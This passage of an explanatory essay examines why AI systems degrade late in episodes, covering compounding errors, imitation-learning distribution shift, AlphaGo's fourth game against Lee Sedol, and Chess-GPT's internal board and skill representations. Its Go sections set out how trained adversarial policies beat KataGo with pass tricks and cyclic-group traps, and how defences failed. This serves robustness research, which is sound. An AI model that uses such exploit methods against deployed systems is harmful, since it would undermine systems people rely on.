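# AI systems that perform well early in an episode and worse once it becomes unfamiliar

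## How performance can fall within an episode, and five possible causes

A chess player who has memorized an opening can play its first dozen moves as well as a grandmaster would. When the opponent makes a move the player never studied, the player has to think, and the player's moves may become much weaker. A spectator who saw only the first dozen moves would badly overrate the player.

AI systems can show the same pattern. Developers train them on records of games, driving sessions, programs and ordinary text. Early situations in a task often resemble those records, because every game of chess begins from the same position and many programming jobs begin in much the same way. Later situations depend on everything that has happened since, and there are far more of them than any training set can hold. Sometimes a system does worse later in a task because, like the chess player, it has reached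 unfamiliar situations. But other things also change late in a task, and some of them would lower performance even if the training data had covered every situation.

An episode is one complete run of a task or game. A state is familiar if it is common in the data a system learned from, and unfamiliar if it is rare or absent there. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those a system meets in use. Step accuracy is the share of steps at a given point in an episode that are correct, regardless of what happened earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to study how long language models can keep up a simple calculation. They distinguish it from task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistakes up to that point. If a chess player loses a rook at move 15 and then finds the best reply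 at move 16, move 16 counts as correct for step accuracy, but the game counts as a failure for task accuracy from move 15 onward.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The first possible cause is that the system reaches unfamiliar states, as the chess player does. To isolate this cause, an experimenter can hold the step number fixed and vary familiarity, for example by comparing the system's moves in two positions from move 20, one that thousands of recorded games have reached and one that none has. The converse test varies the length of the episode while keeping every state equally familiar. If unfamiliarity causes the decline, the system should also perform worse in an unfamiliar position at the very first step. Matching the positions for difficulty is hard, because rare positions are often messy, and messy positions are hard for everyone.

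Errors compound when a task requires many steps to be right, so long tasks fail more often than short ones even if accuracy at each step stays constant. Plotting step accuracy against step number tests for this. If the line is flat while task accuracy falls, compounding explains the whole decline.

Language models may also get worse through self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes when earlier ones are in their context. The context is the text a model reads before each output, and it includes the record of the episode so far, along with any mistakes the model has made. Self-conditioning is plausible because training rewards a model for continuing text in the way it has been going. Researchers can test for it by editing the record to change the share of earlier answers that are wrong, while keeping the step and the number of earlier answers the same. Sinha and colleagues did this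 and found the effect in models that answer directly but not in models that reason before answering.

The record also gets longer, and models may use long contexts less well than short ones, even when every line is correct. An experimenter can isolate this effect by supplying an error-free record and varying only its length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that task length and context length can vary independently, because software around the model can keep the context short during a long task by summarising as it goes. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a steeper decline with shortened histories than with full ones. This is some evidence against context length as the main cause, but a shortened history may also lack something the model needed.

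Finally, the late steps may simply be harder. A programmer, for example, spends the first hour reading files and the last making everything work together. Researchers can test for this by giving the system the late steps as a new task, with a correct starting state and no history. If it still does badly, the cause is the difficulty of those steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes this test in an arithmetic experiment, where steps 25 to 48 of a chain also appear as a new 24-step task that begins from the correct intermediate value.

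Comparing step counts across different kinds of task is no substitute for any of this, because a step is not a standard unit. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents that control a body can break down abruptly on tasks of only a few actions, while agents that browse the web can still perform well at similar counts.

### What a constant error rate does by itself

Compounding deserves its arithmetic, because it is the baseline that any other explanation has to beat. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. The horizon is the number of steps the system can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives

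t = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, that is ln 0.5 / ln p. Rounded up to whole steps:

| Step accuracy p | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Share of 100-step runs without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 224 | 90% |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the horizon by ten, although the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude optimistically that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. They state that they use the two assumptions, constant accuracy and no self-correction, for illustration. In their own experiments, step accuracy did not stay constant.

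Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to more realistic work, using data from the research organisation METR on how often AI agents complete 170 mostly technical tasks and how long people need for them. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is always equally likely to fail at the next moment. Time is measured by how long a human would take. The model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. It gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and doubling that length reduces the chance to 25%. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR had found horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a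 ratio of about 0.25.

On this account nothing gets worse late in an episode. Long tasks just offer more chances to fail.

Curves of this kind can't settle the matter, though. One reason, which Ord noted in a footnote, is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a 0.1% chance of failure per step and half have 5%. At the first step the average hazard is about 2.6%. By step 50 most of the hard tasks have failed, the survivors are nearly all easy, and the average hazard is below 0.5%, even though the hazard within each task hasn't changed. In 2026 Ord concluded from later fits that agents' hazard rates do decline as a task goes on. Zhao objects that the fits cannot show this, and proves that the standard curves, however precisely measured, are also compatible with a hazard that rises within every task. The data record one outcome per run, at one length per task,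 and don't show how the early part of a long task went.

Zhao measured accuracy on the early steps alone. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before. The first 24 steps were identical whether the prompt asked for 24 steps or 48. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Errors on later steps can't explain the difference, because only the first 24 were counted. The model also can't have scored lower because its own wrong answers led to more errors, since a run stopped counting as correct at its first wrong answer.

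A further experiment separated the causes of the drop, which was 9.5 percentage points in that sample. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt lowered performance by 11.5 points and the request for more steps lowered it by 1.3, while a difference in wording raised it by 3.3. For this model, the length of the input caused most of the drop. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered performance on the first 48 steps by 31.5 points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that. These results come from two modest models on one artificial task, so the split may well be different elsewhere. Still, it seems safe to say that a constant rate is an assumption to test, and that the length of a task can affect even its opening steps.

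### A car that had only seen good driving

The oldest technical version of the chess player's explanation comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies a teacher's recorded actions. An early case of the problem involved driving on a road.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network used a coarse camera image and laser range finder readings as input, and had 29 hidden units and 45 possible steering directions. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real roads from a person's driving. He warned that the training would have to include examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as accurate driving.

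Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explains why. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to steer back from the edge. A network driving by itself will occasionally stray, and because it hasn't learned how to respond to the view from there, it may stray further. Pomerleau used software to create the missing pictures. It shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and corrected the steering direction to match. With these added, about five minutes of human driving was enough to train the network for a new road, and it could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

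A mishap in the same paper comes close to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity. Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other when driving the opposite way. The road was the same length, but the ditch was now on the left. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had relied heavily on the position of the ditch and had learned only weak detectors for the road itself.

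### Why the damage can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has T steps, and e is the chance that the learner picks a wrong action in a situation the teacher would have reached. A test on held-out recordings measures e. Each wrong step carries a penalty of 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the following informal argument.

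1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states the teacher would also have reached, so the chance of a mistake at the next step is about e.
2. A mistake at step t can take it somewhere the teacher never goes. The test says nothing about its accuracy there, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong too. Together with the mistake itself, that makes T − t + 1 wrong steps.
3. A mistake at step 1 therefore adds e × T to the expected cost, a mistake at step 2 adds e × (T − 1), and so on down to e × 1 for the last step.
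4. The sum is e × T(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²e. The cost also cannot exceed T, since there are only T steps to get wrong.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the learner would score 99% on the held-out test and, if its mistakes stayed isolated, make one per episode on average. The sum in the last step gives 50.5 mistakes, and T²e gives 100, which is every step of the episode. Both are too high, because a learner can go wrong for the first time only once per episode. Allowing for that brings the worst case down to about 37 wrong steps per episode on average.

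The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. At e = 0.001, the same calculation gives about 5 wrong steps in an episode of 100 steps and about 19 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes were isolated, the number would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell call this "compounding errors", a term that is easy to confuse with the p^t arithmetic, where step accuracy stays constant and only whole-task success falls. Here, step accuracy itself drops sharply once the learner leaves the states it knows, so a plot of accuracy against step number would slope downwards instead of staying flat.

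### Letting the learner find its own trouble

Pomerleau could compute how the road would look from the wrong position, but for most tasks nobody can compute the states missing from the teacher's recordings. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) instead collects them by running the learner. Its method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains the learner on the teacher's recordings. The learner then runs on its own, and for every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it should have taken. These corrections join the old data, the learner trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats.

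After enough rounds, the learner makes at most about u × T × e more wrong steps than the teacher. Here e is an error rate on the states that came up during training, including those the learner itself reached, and u is the most wrong steps a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose a teacher needs about five steps to bring a straying car back, so that u = 5. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 5 wrong steps. It grows linearly with the length of the episode, so an episode twice as long has a bound of 10.

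This all depends on u staying small as episodes get longer, which means that mistakes must be recoverable, as when a car is slightly off centre. If one wrong action ruins everything after it, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The method also needs a teacher who can label whatever states come up, and a learner flexible enough to fit all of them with a low error rate. Keeping e at 0.01 is harder across every sort of awkward state than on a tidy set of recordings.

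Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. More laps by the human expert did not help the ordinary imitator, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. The DAgger learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. Learners trained on their own states eventually learned to do this. The controllers were simple linear ones, but a constant error rate would not explain why data from the learner's own states helped when more data of the familiar kind did not.

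Theoretical results are mixed on how often the quadratic worst case occurs. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no method can escape it, not even one that may question the teacher while learning, because a learner in a state it has never seen can only guess. They also observe that plain imitation learns perfectly from a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that plain imitation can achieve linear growth if it trains with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, if the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, and if the learner applies one set of learned rules at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, scaled for episode length, did not grow with longer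 episodes. The two sets of results are compatible because the pessimistic proof lets the right action differ from step to step, so practice at one step teaches nothing about the next. T²e is best read as an upper limit on how much unfamiliar states could worsen performance, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system comes anywhere near it.

With language models, the unfamiliar part of a state may be the record of the episode. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that an agent's next action depends on its whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, so a distribution shift can occur in that history as well as in the code the agent is working on. This makes the effect of unfamiliar states hard to distinguish from self-conditioning. A record full of the model's own mistakes is also one that the teacher's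 demonstrations never contained, so an experimenter who plants errors in it changes both things at once. One way to separate them would be to train a model on such records together with good continuations. If the extra mistakes went away, unfamiliarity would probably be the better description.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for programming in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. A small student model and a stronger teacher took turns at random within each task, with the teacher's share shrinking as training went on. The teacher supplied the right action at every turn, including the student's. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, 3.6 points more than with the best alternative training method. That alternative also trained the student on states it had reached itself, so familiarity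 with such states cannot fully explain the margin.

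## Go programs led into positions they had rarely seen

Self-play helps a game program in much the same way that DAgger helps a driving program. The program plays against copies of itself and trains on the positions that come up, so the states it reaches on its own become familiar. It may still have learned little about positions that neither copy would play towards. Opponents have twice led very strong Go programs into trouble in such positions, once in a famous match and once in a long series of experiments.

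In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board.

Modern Go programs choose moves with two neural networks and a search. As Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* outlines, a policy network selects likely moves and a value network predicts the winner. Each pass of the search, called a visit, follows a promising line of moves and replies, adds one new position to a tree, scores it with the value network, and uses the score to decide where to look next. The search gives more visits to moves that the policy network assigns a high probability. A program without search plays from its policy network alone.

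### AlphaGo's fourth game

DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaGo. Its policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while its value network learned to predict the winners of self-play games (Silver, 2016). In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, and won the first three.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), in his match report, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. Then Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, and the program resigned after 180 moves. AlphaGo's value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87, according to Hassabis, quoted in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores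 a Win Against Computer* (2016).

Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. That figure is weak evidence about why AlphaGo went wrong, because its own move 37 in the second game was equally improbable and it won that game. The low probability may explain why AlphaGo had explored Lee's move so little before he played it, since its search gives unlikely moves few visits. It doesn't explain the mistake at move 79, because by then the search started from the position after Lee's move. Either the value network misjudged that position or the right answer lay too many moves ahead for the search to find.

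Aja Huang, a DeepMind engineer, raised both possibilities in a talk that June. A listener's notes, in a forum thread that wineandgolover started under the title *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, record them as questions: was the answer too deep in the tree, or did the training set hold too few similar positions? The first explanation would make move 79 a hard step, and the second would make it an unfamiliar state. The notes don't record Huang choosing between them. He said that the latest version found the correct reply, and the listener's impression was that more training was mainly responsible for the improvement. That would fit either explanation, because more training both adds positions and makes a program stronger at hard ones.

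Other DeepMind staff leaned towards missing knowledge as the explanation. After the game, lead researcher David Silver said in a statement printed by beSUCCESS that AlphaGo improves from self-play, so it is hard to tell where the holes in its knowledge will be, and that a strong player might push it into one. A year later, in remarks reproduced by TechYes, Hassabis spoke of "knowledge gaps" that Lee had exposed and said the team had worked on getting the program to learn such positions. Okun reports that the new version trained both networks on games its predecessors had played against themselves, whereas the version that played Lee had drawn on human games. Because the program had changed in these other ways too, we can't infer from the repair which cause was at work.

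A general weakness in long games is easier to rule out. The fifth game lasted 280 moves, a hundred more than the fourth, and AlphaGo won it after a long and difficult endgame. The commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo made a similar mistake in the middle of the board at move 48, then played very well there.

### An opponent trained on one program's weaknesses

A single game can't be rerun with one thing changed, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues could play thousands of games for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They targeted KataGo, which learns by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

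The researchers trained a new network, the adversary, from random weights by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, so it planned against KataGo specifically instead of against good play in general. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

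The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the scoring rules made KataGo the loser, and it won 99.9% of games. After KataGo's last move, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that these games were very unlike KataGo's self-play. Their best evidence is that the adversary's own value network, which had trained on such games, could judge the positions accurately. It predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and the adversary won 98.8%.

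The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the procedure. The new adversary instead leads KataGo into building a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed loop with some of the adversary's stones inside. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group that looked dead. From move 74 it slowly encircled the KataGo stones surrounding that group. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved those stones with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and nothing in the remaining 109 moves could rescue the game. The quadratic bound allows for unrecoverable mistakes of this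 kind. In such games KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture.

The adversary is otherwise a bad player. It loses to amateurs and earned a novice's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Since it still beats a superhuman program, it must be exploiting something particular to that program.

People can exploit the weakness too. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The strategy also worked against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The trained adversary had learned details of KataGo rather than the general idea the expert used, and it won only 6.1% of games against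 Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained on.

### What more search repaired

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it uses 4,096 visits per move. Using ten million visits takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

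With more search, KataGo might win more often because it judges cyclic groups better or because it creates fewer of them. To separate these effects, the expert picked ten games KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two, and with 500,000 in eight. The cyclic group was already on the board in these positions, so the gain must come from better judgement.

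The earlier adversary had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. Training against KataGo with more visits produced traps that take more moves to complete. In 25 games from each matchup, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it for the earlier adversary, and 8.4 moves after for the final one, which was playing against 10 million visits. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

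This is roughly what one would expect if the fault is in the networks, since search doesn't change them. Search can compensate for a false evaluation when the capture is few enough moves away to appear in the tree, but an adversary can respond by setting up a capture that is more moves away.

### Three attempts at a defence

If unfamiliarity is the cause, training KataGo on some cyclic groups should help. David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such groups. Within about six months, the original adversary's win rate against KataGo without search fell from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack. Against the old KataGo, the retrained adversary won 56% of games, compared with 97%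 before retraining.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing three defences. The first was Wu's, after more than a year of additional training. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones.

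| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defender | New adversary from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
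| Same defender | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Newly trained attackers beat every defence, though some defences were much harder to beat than others. After the arms race, an adversary that had not taken part in it did well against the defender when the defender used little search, but stalled when it used more. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo even with more search, so the defensive training did make KataGo harder to beat.

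These results are hard to explain by a lack of exposure alone. By the end of the arms race, KataGo had trained on many games with cyclic groups and beat the earlier adversaries more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. New attacks still beat it by changing the size and place of the loop or the stones inside it. To a human, these differences are slight and the defence is no harder. KataGo had learned to handle particular cyclic groups without learning a rule that covered the rest. Whether a new variant is unfamiliar depends on what the program has learned to treat as similar, which can't be determined by counting training examples.

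The vision transformer also lost, so the problem is not due to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never explore such positions.

### Chosen and accidental unfamiliarity

Nearly every position in the middle of a Go game is an exact arrangement of stones that never occurred in KataGo's training. KataGo still plays most of these positions better than any human, so a new arrangement alone isn't enough to make it fail.

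Wang and colleagues also tried some crude ways of producing strange games. One hand-written opponent played random moves around the edge of the board, another laid its stones in a spiral, and a third mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as white against KataGo without search. With four or more visits, or with the rule against early passing, KataGo had little trouble with any of them. The cyclic adversary's games are also odd from the opening, and KataGo still builds a large lead in them.

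The researchers ran a closer test with pairs of almost identical positions. They broke a cyclic group by swapping the colours of a stone or two, choosing the swap so that the best moves, the safety of every group and the score stayed the same or nearly the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The loop explains the difference, because both boards were at the same stage of the game and about equally difficult for a human, which rules out length and earlier mistakes. Wu hypothesises that information travels round the loop inside the network, which counts the same liberties repeatedly and so rates the group as very safe. Cyclic groups are rare in normal play, which would explain why self-play had not corrected the error.

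KataGo's failure is therefore a specific blind spot, and blind spots can also appear early in a game. Go programs have misplayed some complicated standard openings, for example, and Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding a large collection of variations to its training. The cyclic trap comes late mainly because a loop takes many moves to build and surround.

The adversary also steered games toward positions that KataGo handled badly. It practised against a copy of KataGo and was rewarded in training for finding whatever KataGo did worst. Its 97% win rate measures how often KataGo loses once an opponent has found a weakness, and that weakness may never come up in an ordinary game. Lee Sedol's match falls between these two cases. Redmond thought Lee had been probing for weaknesses in the first two games, but Lee had no copy of AlphaGo to practise on, and Inverse reports that he said move 78 was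 the only good move he could see.

Testing whether a program gets worse as an ordinary game becomes unfamiliar would require sorting positions by how common they are, in games where the opponent isn't looking for a weakness in the program. This is easier in chess, partly because chess engines can serve as a control.

Tests on ordinary games can also easily miss this weakness. Suppose that one ordinary game in 1,000 contained a cyclic group and that KataGo lost every such game. A test of 10,000 games would include only about ten of these losses, but an opponent who knew the plan could create a cyclic group in almost every game. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. After they published it, other people used it to beat several of the top programs.

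## Language models playing whole games of chess

Chess players record their games as text, so a language model can learn to play by predicting how such records continue. In the usual notation, each square has a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8. The record "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moves a pawn to e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight to f3. The notation gives the square where a piece lands but usually not the square it came from. To know which moves are legal next, a reader has to work out the position from all the moves so far.

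Players favour a few well-tried openings, so the same first moves recur throughout any large collection of games, but games soon diverge. If players always chose between three equally popular moves, there would be 3^18, or about 387 million, possible games after nine moves by each side. A new game would then have only about a 4% chance of matching one in a collection of 16 million. Real players' choices are less even, so some openings stay familiar for longer.

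### GPT-2 loses its queen

In January 2020, Shawn Presser trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on chess records. He reported that it began to blunder at about move 13 and suspected that it had lost track of the board.

*A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Alexander, 2020) describes a game between GPT-2 and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rarely plays chess. At move 7, GPT-2 moved its queen to a5, on the same diagonal as the white king, with a knight between them. At move 13 it played queen to a5 again. By then the king had castled, the knight had moved off the diagonal, and White's own queen stood where the king had been, so Alexander used it to take GPT-2's queen. A reader, ggreer, analysed the game with an engine and found it close until that point. He noted that queen to a5 is often a check.

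The writer Gwern Branwen, who had passed the idea to Presser, suggested that Alexander's weak play had accidentally taken GPT-2 outside its training. In the comments under the post, he also said that any long game could cause trouble because GPT-2 doesn't keep track of the board. It has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves each time, with a fixed amount of computation, and a long enough list leaves none for planning. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, noted that GPT-2 only predicts how a game will continue, so after blunders it might predict bad moves for both players, including itself.

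One game isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the positions became stranger, the record longer and the blunders more numerous at the same time. Odd play wasn't necessary to beat GPT-2, since Ggreer checkmated it in 29 moves with what he called solid chess.

### Chess-GPT and its picture of the board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied the question with models small enough to examine internally. He trained two, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. One had 50 million parameters in 16 layers and the other had 25 million in 8. He trained them only to predict the next character in the game records and gave them no rules or diagrams.

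The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64%, counting draws as half, against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, rated about 1300 Elo. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for 400. Memorised games can't account for the result, because Karvonen checked 100 of the model's games and none of them matched a game in the training data by the tenth move.

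Even with a legal-move rate of 99.8%, about 8% of games in which the model made 40 moves would contain an illegal attempt if errors were independent. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen remarks that even the 8-layer model can make a legal move 80 turns into a game, but he gives the legal-move rate only as an average over whole games. He also describes how he had overstated the model's results by counting games as draws if they were still running when they reached its context limit of about 180 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). When he had Stockfish judge the final positions, 77% of those games were counted as wins for Stockfish.

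Karvonen trained linear probes to test whether the model keeps track of the board. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each of the 64 squares, a probe multiplied the 512 activations at one layer by a table of weights to give a probability for each of 13 options (an empty square or one of the 12 kinds of piece). On 10,000 games outside the training data, the best probe identified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. If errors were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would get every square right on only about 77% of boards.

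A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also edited the activations. He found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, but left the written record of the game unchanged. If the model relies on this internal board, it should then play as if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. Chess-GPT therefore relies on an internal board, though a slightly blurred one, since the edit also made other pieces less distinct.

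### Twenty random moves

Karvonen then had the models play from positions reached by 20 randomly chosen moves. Across 5,000 games, the larger model's score against Stockfish's weakest level fell from 69.6% in normal games to 16.7%, and the smaller model's fell from 49.6% to 15.7%. The larger model's normal score differs from the earlier 64% because Karvonen limited Stockfish's search differently.

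The length of the record doesn't explain the drop, because every ordinary game also passes through its first 20 moves. But random moves might spoil a game for anyone. A reader suggested that they could push any two players towards even results, and proposed testing this with another chess program. Karvonen had two levels of Stockfish play each other, with 5,000 games per setting and a margin of error of about one percentage point:

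| Stronger engine's score | Normal start | After 20 random moves | After 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

The better engine kept its advantage after the random moves. It always had White, which may have helped if a random position favours whoever moves first. Even so, a general drift towards even results could not explain Chess-GPT's fall from 70% to 17%. The random moves hurt only Chess-GPT, which continues a record of the game, whereas Stockfish searches ahead from whatever position is on the board.

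### Adding skill to the activations

Lichess players range from weak to very strong, so predicting their moves well requires some estimate of their skill. Karvonen trained another probe to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right for 90.5% of players. When he ran it on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. By itself this is weak evidence, because the probe could only output low or high skill and had not been trained on such games.

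The stronger evidence comes from changing the estimate. Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by high-rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players, between moves 25 and 35, and subtracted the low average from the high one. This gives a direction, v, that points from weak play towards strong play. During a game, he replaced the activations x at several layers with

x + αv

where α sets the size of the push. If α is too large, the model produces illegal moves and random characters, so he kept it small enough for more than 98% of moves to remain legal. Subtracting v pushes the model towards weak play.

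| Model and start | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the skill direction restored half of the larger model's lost performance and a little under half of the smaller model's. This involved no further training, so the models must already have been able to play those positions better than they did. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen argues that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between poor players, so a good predictor continues it with poor moves. Gurkenglas had guessed much the same about GPT-2 four years earlier.

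Adding the skill direction raised the model's score by only 2.7 points from the normal start, which suggests that it corrects a mistaken estimate of the players' skill rather than making the model better at everything. This evidence is limited, because the average player in the training data was rated 1690, above the model's own level, so the model was probably already predicting fairly strong play. Subtracting skill gives stronger evidence (right-hand column). The larger model then scored 11.9% from the normal starting position, worse than it did after random moves with no change. A low estimate of the players' skill is therefore enough to ruin its play even in familiar positions.

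The other half of the loss is unexplained. Karvonen thinks the model may genuinely struggle with positions so unlike its training data, or that a less crude intervention might recover more of it.

So a drop in performance doesn't necessarily show a lack of ability. Knowing this doesn't help someone who needs the model to win, but it changes the remedy. A model that can't play strange positions needs training on them, whereas one that is imitating a weak player may only need a signal that it should play well. A prompt can give that signal in words. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, with a header above the moves that named the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800.

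This explanation doesn't apply to KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups, because KataGo was trained to win rather than to predict other players' moves.

### Legal moves in strange positions and late in the game

Whether a model plays legal moves is easier to interpret than whether it wins, because weak players also play legal moves, and a model imitating one should too.

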